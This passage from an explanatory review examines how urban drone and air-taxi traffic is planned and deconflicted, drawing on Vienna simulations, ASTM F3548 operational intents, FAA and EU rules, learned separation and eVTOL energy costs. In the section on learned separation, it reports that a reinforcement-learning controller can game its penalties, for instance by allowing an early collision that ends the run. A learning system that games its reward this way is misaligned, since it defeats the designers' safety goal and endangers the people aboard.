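Aircraft that have to share a runway still need exact times. The tubes spaced arrivals best, while the other designs sometimes brought aircraft to the same landing site less than a minute apart. The best structure also depends on where people want to go. Metropolis spread its 1,600 landing sites evenly over the area, so no single set of routes suited most flights. Fixed routes could work better between a few large airports.

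### Streets leave little room to turn

The layers' advantages depend on straight flights and room to manoeuvre, which drones flying between buildings lack. In *Limitations of Conflict Prevention and Resolution in Constrained Very Low-Level Urban Airspace* (2021), Badea, Morfin Veytia and colleagues simulated drones above the streets of a 4.4-square-kilometre part of Vienna. They made every street one-way and compared a single cruising level with a layered design that had one level for streets running mainly north or south, another for streets running mainly east or west, and a third between them for turns.

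The drones could resolve conflicts only by changing speed. This can work at a crossing, where one drone slows down and lets the other pass. If two drones are flying towards each other on the same line, slowing down only delays the collision.

Altitude layers reduced the number of conflicts, as they had in open airspace. But when the drones also used conflict resolution, the layers made little difference to losses of separation at the lowest and highest traffic densities. Many of the remaining problems arose during turns, when drones from both cruising layers moved into the same turning layer. Streets also bend and merge, so some streets in the same layer met, and a drone could not keep to a narrow range of headings for its whole flight.

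State-based detection worked badly for the same reason. With a look-ahead time of 10 seconds, it predicted conflicts between drones on streets that did not intersect, and it could miss a real conflict until a drone had turned a corner.

Resolution prevented some losses of separation but increased the number of conflicts the software detected. This increase would make the domino effect parameter positive. The paper's conclusion states that conflicts fell, but its results show that they rose. Part of the increase came from counting the same pair several times, as when a drone slowed down behind another, sped up and caught it again, so the figures don't measure how many new conflicts resolution caused.

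Resolving conflicts also made drones cross the boundaries around buildings more often. A drone normally slowed from 30 knots to 10 before a sharp turn, but the resolution software could make it keep a higher speed until the conflict was over. For the same sideways acceleration, the radius of a turn grows with the square of the speed, so a turn at 30 knots needs nine times the radius of one at 10. The drone could therefore overshoot the corner and enter the space reserved for a building.

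On average, only three to seven drones were in the air at once, so the simulations are better evidence of how resolution fails between buildings than of how often it would fail in a busy city. Badea and colleagues suggest using each drone's planned route to detect conflicts, and considering buildings and turning speeds when choosing a manoeuvre.

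## Drones and air taxis: automatic avoidance on top of planned routes

Services for drone traffic, known as U-space in Europe and UTM in the United States, hold a plan for every participating flight. Before take-off, their software compares each new plan with the others, which flow management for airliners does not do. In the air, software may resolve conflicts and avoid collisions automatically. An automatic manoeuvre can therefore change a flight's plan before anyone has checked how the change affects other flights that rely on it.

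### Reserving a volume of airspace

ASTM International's standard F3548 describes the usual planning method. An operator files an operational intent, which is a chain of four-dimensional volumes. Each volume has a horizontal outline, a lowest and highest altitude, and a start and end time.

Suppose a drone will fly 3 kilometres at 15 metres a second, which takes 200 seconds, and the operator allows a 15-second margin at each end of a reservation. A single volume covering the whole route would be reserved for 230 seconds. If the operator divides the route into four equal volumes, the drone spends 50 seconds in each, so each is reserved for only 80 seconds.

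Operators use separate service providers, which have to exchange their plans:

1. The operator's provider looks in a shared index to find which other providers hold intents nearby, and requests the details from them.
2. It checks whether any of the new volumes overlaps another flight's volume in both space and time. If one does, the operator normally has to change the route, altitude or time, unless the new flight has higher priority.
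3. It records the accepted intent in the index, so that later flights can plan around it.
4. During the flight, it compares the drone's position with the reserved volumes. This is called conformance monitoring.
5. If the drone leaves its volumes, the provider warns the others and publishes the area where the drone may be. The drone then has to return to its volumes, or the operator has to get a new intent accepted.

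As with airliners, wider margins use up airspace. At one level, a crossing can handle at most 360 flights an hour if each reserves it for 10 seconds, but only 60 if each reserves it for a minute.

Airbus and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tested this kind of planning in simulated drone traffic over Denver. Airbus' *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation* reports that the planning reduced mid-air collisions by 99 per cent when participation was high and flights met the standard's 95 per cent conformance rate. When only 75 per cent of flights took part, the benefit fell by 25 per cent in simple traffic and 41 per cent in complex traffic.

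Counting pairs of flights explains most of the larger drop. If planning protects two flights from each other only when both take part, 75 per cent participation covers 0.75², or 56 per cent, of the pairs, so the benefit should fall by 44 per cent.

Airbus built the planning services that it tested, so an independent replication would be valuable. The simulation also made drones deviate from their plans by adding navigation and guidance errors. Such errors are usually small, whereas a late take-off or an avoidance manoeuvre can put a drone well outside its volumes. Airbus lists weather and restricted airspace among the factors still to study.

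### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, most small commercial drones still fly under the FAA's Part 107 rules. The pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver, and the pilot must give way to all other aircraft. The rules do not require avoidance equipment on board.

A new set of rules, Part 108, would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's proposal includes planning flights to avoid other drones, conformance monitoring, and the ability to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their positions. The rules were still a proposal in August, when *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) examined what they could do for commercial drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final version was under federal review on 3 December, with a deadline that month.

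The European Union's U-space regulation has applied since January 2023 in airspace that member states designate. Each drone flight there needs authorisation from a service provider, which must check that the flight does not overlap another authorised flight in space and time. An operator who cannot stay within the permitted deviations must request a new authorisation. The regulation does not require an on-board avoidance system. For riskier flights, the operator must show the national authority how the drone will avoid other aircraft, and the authority can make detect-and-avoid equipment a condition of approval.

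Both systems therefore treat planning and avoidance as separate requirements. Neither requires an aircraft to stay inside its reserved volume during an avoidance manoeuvre, and such a requirement would be unwise, since the only safe manoeuvre may take the aircraft outside it.

### How one manoeuvre spreads through a plan

If two drones fly at 15 metres a second along streets that cross at a right angle, and the separation minimum is 32 metres, they have to be 45 metres apart at the crossing by the rule for flights A and B. That is 3 seconds of flight, compared with 53 seconds for the airliners.

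Suppose both drones are due at the crossing at the same moment. Ten seconds beforehand, the software slows the second drone to 11 metres a second until the first has passed. They miss each other by 32 metres, and the second drone returns to its normal speed about 3 seconds behind schedule. If it was due at the next crossing 3 seconds ahead of a third drone, the second and third drones will now arrive together.

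The second drone can try to catch up. At its top speed of 18 metres a second, it gains 3 metres on its plan every second, so it needs 15 seconds and 270 metres to recover, and it will be late at every crossing on the way.

If the reserved volumes had a 15-second margin, the drone would still be inside them after this delay, and the third drone's operator could not have planned to pass so close behind. But if the drone has to hover for 20 seconds, its reservation for the current volume may expire. Another flight with an accepted plan may then enter the same space, and its operator has no reason to expect a drone there.

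A turn uses up the margin faster. A drone in the middle of a volume 60 metres wide leaves it 4 seconds after turning 30 degrees to one side. Collision avoidance software for drones, such as ACAS sXu, does not account for the reserved volumes when it chooses a manoeuvre.

A drone with only 10 seconds' warning of a conflict usually has to manoeuvre before its operator can publish a new intent. The operator's software then has to plan a route from the drone's new position, check it against the other intents and publish it. Until the other operators receive the new intent, they plan around the old one, as a control centre does after an open vector. If other flights have already reserved the airspace ahead, the drone may also have to wait in the air, draining its battery.

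### Four kinds of plan over Vienna

In the Delft University of Technology doctoral thesis *Conflict Detection and Resolution for Constrained Urban Airspace*, Badea (2025) measured how well different plans survive such disturbances. *Evaluating the Synergy of Conflict Detection and Resolution Services* (Badea, Vidosavljevic and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment.

The simulated drones flew above one-way streets in central Vienna, at ten levels 50 feet apart. Each drone stayed at one level for the whole cruise. Between 120 and 240 drones took off every minute for an hour and a half, which is more than forecasters expect in the near future. Badea compared four kinds of plan:

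| Plan | What the planner decides |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing: shortest route, chosen departure time, random level |
| Altitude | The level only |
| Route | The level, route and departure time |
| Timed | The same, plus a required time at every point on the route |

For the last two, the planner looked for the shortest total travel time that kept every pair of flights apart. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the times two flights take to reach a crossing if they leave on schedule, *d*₁ and *d*₂ their delays on the ground, and *s* the necessary gap, which depends on who goes first. Unless the flights have different levels or one of them takes another route, the plan must satisfy

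$$t_1+d_1+s_{12}\le t_2+d_2 \quad\text{or}\quad t_2+d_2+s_{21}\le t_1+d_1 .$$

The planner left no extra room for wind or late take-offs.

In half the runs, the drones also resolved conflicts in the air. They used state-based detection with a look-ahead time of 10 seconds and could only change speed. The drone in front, or closer to the crossing, had priority, and the other slowed down.

Badea then added disturbances at a traffic level of 180 take-offs a minute. In some runs, a wind of 2, 4 or 6 metres a second blew across the rooftops, and the component along each street affected the drones flying there. In others, 10, 30 or 50 per cent of flights left late, by an average of 10, 30 or 60 seconds and never more than five minutes. There were 960 runs in all.

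| Conditions | Losses of separation with planning alone | Effect of adding resolution in the air |
|---|---|---|
| No wind or delay | Choosing levels brought the largest relative reduction; timed plans had the fewest | Fewer with every plan; timed plans with resolution did best |
| Wind | Altitude and route plans suffered even at 2 metres a second; timed plans coped with light wind only | Partly offset the increase |
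| Late take-offs | A large increase with every plan, even when 10 per cent of flights left an average of 10 seconds late | Partly offset the increase and made the remaining cases less severe |

Altitude and route plans gave almost the same results. The planner could remove most conflicts by choosing altitudes, so most flights kept their shortest route and preferred departure time. The timed plans did better because they made the drones correct their speed along the way.

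The drones' top speed limits that correction, which explains the results in wind. The drones cruised at 15 metres a second and could reach 18, so they could make up for a headwind of up to 3 metres a second. Against a headwind of 4 metres a second along the street, a drone at full speed falls behind by a metre every second, or 32 metres in about half a minute.

A late take-off is worse. A drone that leaves 10 seconds late is 150 metres behind its plan, more than three times the gap it needs at a crossing. It would need 50 seconds and 900 metres of straight flight at top speed to catch up, and longer on a route with sharp turns, because it has to slow down for each one.

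Badea and colleagues concluded that relying more on conflict resolution in the air could allow less detailed plans, and that planning and resolution would then work better together. The experiment makes this plausible but does not establish it. In calm conditions, the most detailed plans were the safest, with or without resolution. Delay damaged every kind of plan, including the simple ones. A proper test would need a plan that was loose by design and a resolution method better suited to streets.

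### Knowing the streets and knowing the plan

They had already developed a resolution method for streets. Badea, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *The Benefits of Using Intent Information in Tactical Conflict Resolution*, compared drones with three levels of knowledge:

- **State only:** the positions and velocities of other drones.
- **State and street map:** the drone also considers every street that another drone could take, and prepares for a meeting at each possible crossing. The researchers call this the worst-case method.
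- **State, street map and intent:** other drones also broadcast their next stretch of route.

In the second and third methods, the drone that will reach the crossing later stops short of it and lets the other pass. It brakes as late as it can, since the other drone may turn into a different street first, which would remove the predicted conflict without any avoidance manoeuvre. Stopping from 15 metres a second, with a deceleration of 3.5 metres a second every second, takes about 32 metres and just over 4 seconds.

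The researchers simulated between 100 and 600 drones at a single level over Vienna. Without wind, all three methods prevented at least 70 per cent of losses of separation. The two that used the street map did much better than the state-only method, and their advantage grew with traffic. Sharing intent as well as using the map brought almost no further benefit. In the heaviest traffic, flights took about 30 seconds (roughly 5 per cent) longer with the methods that stopped drones before crossings than with the state-only method.

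Strong wind reversed the ranking, and the state-only method had the fewest losses of separation. The other two methods rely on estimating which drone will reach a crossing first and on matching the speed of a drone ahead. The estimates and the speed matching both become unreliable when the wind changes from street to street. The state-only method makes a cruder prediction but corrects it with every update.

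A year earlier, some of the same researchers had reported in *Unifying Tactical Conflict Prevention, Detection, and Resolution Methods* (Badea, Morfin Veytia and colleagues, 2023) that sharing intent could greatly improve safety. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to, because a broadcast route also shows other drones which way the street bends, and the later study found that drones can get most of the benefit from a map they already carry. Using the map also avoids the weaknesses of broadcast plans that Hoekstra listed for airliners.

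### Limiting the flow at each crossing

In *Resilient conflict detection and resolution for high-uncertainty constrained urban airspace operations*, Badea, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2025) then tested a deliberately loose plan. Their planner limits how many flights may pass a crossing at one level within a short time window, rather than trying to separate each pair, and leaves the remaining conflicts to the drones.

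For each flight, the planner chooses a level and one of five routes. Let *z<sub>p,y</sub>* be 1 if a flight gets route *p* and level *y*, and let *x<sub>p,n,θ</sub>* be 1 if that route reaches crossing *n* during window *θ*. At every crossing and level, and in every window, the plan should satisfy

$$\sum_{p} x_{p,n,\theta}\,z_{p,y}\le C_n .$$

The researchers set the limit *C<sub>n</sub>* to one drone and tried windows of 5, 10 and 20 seconds. They also made the windows overlap, so that two drones could not pass together at the boundary between two windows.

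They compared this planner with timed plans in 660 runs totalling more than 7 million flights, with 120 take-offs a minute. When 30 per cent of flights left late, by an average of 30 seconds, losses of separation rose sharply under timed plans but changed little under flow limits. The safest combination was 20-second windows with the worst-case method, even without wind or delay. Flights took on average about 20 seconds, or roughly 5 per cent, longer than with timed plans, but at least 80 per cent still flew their shortest route.

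In light wind, timed plans also worked well because the drones could adjust their speed. The paper is inconsistent about flow limits. According to its conclusion, the strictest limits were safer whatever the resolution method, but according to its discussion, timed plans did better with the ordinary slow-down method.

The comparison also changes both the planning method and the gap between drones at crossings. If each new window starts halfway through the one before, any two drones at the same level must be at least half a window apart in the plan. A 20-second window therefore guarantees a 10-second gap, while the timed plans left only the minimum gap of about 3 seconds at a right-angled crossing. A 5-second window guarantees only 2.5 seconds. With that window and the longest delays, flow limits did no better than timed plans when the drones used the worst-case method. Much of the resilience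 may therefore come from the extra room at crossings. A fairer test would give timed plans the same 10-second gaps.

Computing time is a practical obstacle. With 20-second windows, the planner used its full 30-minute allowance for every batch of flights. It took between 6 and 26 minutes to find a first plan that respected all the limits, and in at least one batch it never found one. These times are long for a service that might promise delivery within half an hour.

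### Central, hybrid and distributed control

The European project Metropolis II compared central, distributed and hybrid designs over Vienna to find out how much of this work a central service should do.

In the distributed design that Badea and colleagues describe, each operator planned its own route without seeing anyone else's, and the drones resolved all conflicts in the air. A central service only counted the drones in each area and published congestion levels, much as a navigation app does for drivers, so that operators could reroute their drones during the flight. In the centre the drones followed the streets, and on the outskirts they flew directly to their destinations.

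The project concluded that a hybrid combines the strengths of both approaches. A central planner can use the airspace better, while drones that decide for themselves react faster to surprises and can fly in large numbers. The later Vienna experiments support that division of work, since resolving conflicts in flight helped with every kind of plan, and no plan coped with late departures on its own.

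Drones can also change route in flight. *Very-low-level U-space Conflict Detection and Resolution* (Badea, Morfin Veytia and colleagues, 2025) summarises a method that groups current conflicts into clusters, penalises routes through the busiest clusters, and lets each drone search for a better route. In heavy traffic, the method cut losses of separation by up to 30 per cent and lengthened flights by less than 6 per cent.

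Under F3548, however, every such change of route would need a new operational intent. If many drones left the same hotspot at once, their operators would compete for the same free volumes, and the drones could create a new hotspot elsewhere. According to the study of flow limits, rerouting in flight can destabilise dense traffic, which is one reason its planner fixes the route before departure.

### Balancing demand before learned separation

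Resolution software can also learn its own rules through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour according to rewards and penalties. In *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, Chen, Evans and colleagues trained such a program to separate air taxis by changing their speed.

Two of the three routes in the simulated airspace merged, and the third crossed the combined stream. Every four seconds, the program instructed each aircraft to speed up by 5 knots, slow down by 5 knots or do nothing. It received penalties for bringing aircraft too close together, for flying time and for unnecessary speed changes.

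Learning became harder as traffic grew. With at most six aircraft passing each bottleneck in 200 seconds, the program settled on a good policy after about 30,000 training runs. With at most eight, it had not settled on one after more than 100,000, and with no limit on the number of aircraft, it never learned to keep them apart reliably. In very dense traffic, it can learn a bad policy, such as making every aircraft wait in the air or allowing an early collision that ends the run before more penalties build up. A trained program may also give bad advice in traffic denser than any in its training.

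If two merging aircraft react to each other, both may slow down and stay in conflict. Chen and colleagues therefore made each aircraft react only to those ahead of it, which gave the pair a clear order and made training more reliable.

Their main remedy for density was to balance demand before take-off. A planner divided time at each bottleneck into 200-second windows and held aircraft on the ground if their window was full. The highest limit that kept estimated collisions below the target of 0.94 per 100,000 flight hours was one aircraft per window with no conflict resolution in the air, four with a simple set of written rules, and seven with the learned program. The table gives the results for the heaviest demand.

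| Method | Estimated collisions per 100,000 flight hours | Average ground delay | Average delay in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 205.5 | 29 s | 0 s |
| Written rules | 908.3 | 29 s | 260 s |
| Learned program | 195.5 | 29 s | 71 s |
| Balancing, limit of 1 | 0 | 43 min | 0 s |
| Balancing, limit of 4, and written rules | 0.74 | 8 min 25 s | 15 s |
| Balancing, limit of 7, and learned program | 0.66 | 2 min 38 s | 31 s |

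Without balancing, the learned program was barely safer than no intervention. The written rules were more than four times worse than no intervention, because aircraft slowed to their minimum speed and blocked those behind them. Balancing made both methods far safer, and the learned program then needed much less ground delay than the written rules.

The collision figures depend on a generous assumption. Chen and colleagues did not simulate collision avoidance, but multiplied the number of near mid-air collisions by 0.005 to account for ACAS X, and by a similar factor for the chance that a near miss becomes a collision:

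$$\text{collisions} = 0.005038\times0.005\times\text{near mid-air collisions} .$$

A rate of 0.66 collisions per 100,000 hours implies about one near mid-air collision every four flight hours, which the paper defines as any approach within 150 metres at the same altitude. ICAO's concept rules out taking credit for ACAS X, and without that credit the estimate would be 132 collisions per 100,000 hours, about 140 times the target. The experiment is good evidence that balancing helps learned separation, but it does not show that seven aircraft per window would be safe.

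Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the two layers disturb each other. The planner assumes fixed flying times, but the resolution program changes speeds, which changes arrival times. In a larger network, these errors could build up from one bottleneck to the next and make balancing less effective. The average delay in the air is 31 seconds. If every flight reached a bottleneck that late, and planned arrivals were spread evenly across each 200-second window, about one in seven flights would slip into the next window. The researchers suggest that the planner use a range of likely arrival times.

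### The energy cost of avoidance

Battery-powered aircraft have little energy to spare for delays and detours. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, estimated the cost for an air taxi with six tilting rotors, similar to the Joby S4. (An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically.)

In simulations, between 10 and 60 aircraft at a time crossed a circular area 20 nautical miles wide, all at 2,000 feet. They detected conflicts up to 90 seconds ahead and resolved them with modified voltage potential, the method in Hoekstra's self-separation concept. There were no near mid-air collisions in almost 72,000 crossings.

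| Aircraft in the area | Median extra energy | 95 per cent of flights stayed below | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98% | 4.51% | 6.98% |
| 30 | 1.00% | 3.87% | 24.87% |
| 60 | 1.44% | 5.30% | 44.23% |

The energy a typical flight uses to resolve conflicts hardly depends on traffic density, but the worst cases become much worse as density rises. In those cases, an aircraft had to avoid several others for a long time. Zongo and Wei suggest an energy reserve of 4 to 5 per cent for conflict resolution, which would be too little for slightly more than one flight in twenty at the highest density.

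The figures also leave out part of the cost. The researchers divided each flight's energy by the distance it actually flew, so they measured extra energy per mile. An aircraft that flew a 5 per cent longer route at its most efficient speed would use about 5 per cent more energy but would show no increase in the table. If *δ* is the increase per mile and *L* the length of the route, the full ratio is

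$$\frac{E_{\text{actual}}}{E_{\text{planned}}}=(1+\delta)\,\frac{L_{\text{actual}}}{L_{\text{planned}}} .$$

If the aircraft used 5.3 per cent more energy per mile and flew a route 5 per cent longer, it would use 10.6 per cent more energy than planned.

The simulated aircraft had no planned routes or arrival times, so none had to speed up to meet a later slot or hover until a landing pad was free. Hovering takes much more power than cruising, and Zongo and Wei say conflicts near landing sites would probably raise the total.

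They also trained a program to predict the extra energy from conditions at the start of the cruise. Its predictions were off by about one percentage point on average, but it explained only 22 per cent of the variation between flights, because much of that variation depends on traffic the aircraft has yet to meet. Its safety margins were more useful. The range meant to contain 90 per cent of results contained 98 per cent, so an operator could use the upper end as a cautious reserve for each flight.

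### Moving everyone else

Sometimes other aircraft have to move because one cannot change its route, such as an aircraft that has lost all thrust and has to glide to a landing site within reach. *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) presents software that treats the gliding aircraft's path as a priority trajectory and changes the plans of nearby traffic.

The software first searches for a glide path that the aircraft can fly in the current wind, while avoiding closed airspace and densely populated areas. It compares possible paths with the known intentions of other aircraft and prefers those with fewer conflicts. To allow for uncertain positions, it adds the likely errors to the required distances. Let *R<sub>H</sub>* and *R<sub>V</sub>* be the horizontal and vertical minimums, *r<sub>H</sub>* and *r<sub>V</sub>* the estimated distances between two aircraft, and *e<sub>H</sub>*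 and *e<sub>V</sub>* the allowances for error. The pair is safely separated if

$$r_H>R_H+e_H \quad\text{or}\quad r_V>R_V+e_V .$$

If conflicts remain, the software looks for changes to the other aircraft's trajectories. It considers what each type of aircraft can do and checks whether the new path would cause a secondary conflict. TCAS and ACAS X cannot coordinate traffic this way because they cannot protect one aircraft's entire route.

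The researchers tested the software on more than 900 simulated forced landings in recorded traffic around Washington, D.C. The software found a workable advisory for all 575 separate conflicts with other aircraft, and 93.5 per cent of the advisories met the 35-second threshold in a US standard for detect-and-avoid systems. Planning the landing, calculating the advisory and exchanging messages with the other aircraft took at most 5.7 seconds.

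The method relies on the other aircraft sharing their intentions and following the advisories. Nobody in the recorded traffic could refuse an advisory or respond late, so the test is better evidence of how fast the method calculates than of how real crews would react. Tekaslan and colleagues have not yet measured how much the advisories delay other flights. Under F3548, a drone flight would also need a new operational intent each time an advisory took it outside its reserved volumes, and several operators might need one within the same few seconds.
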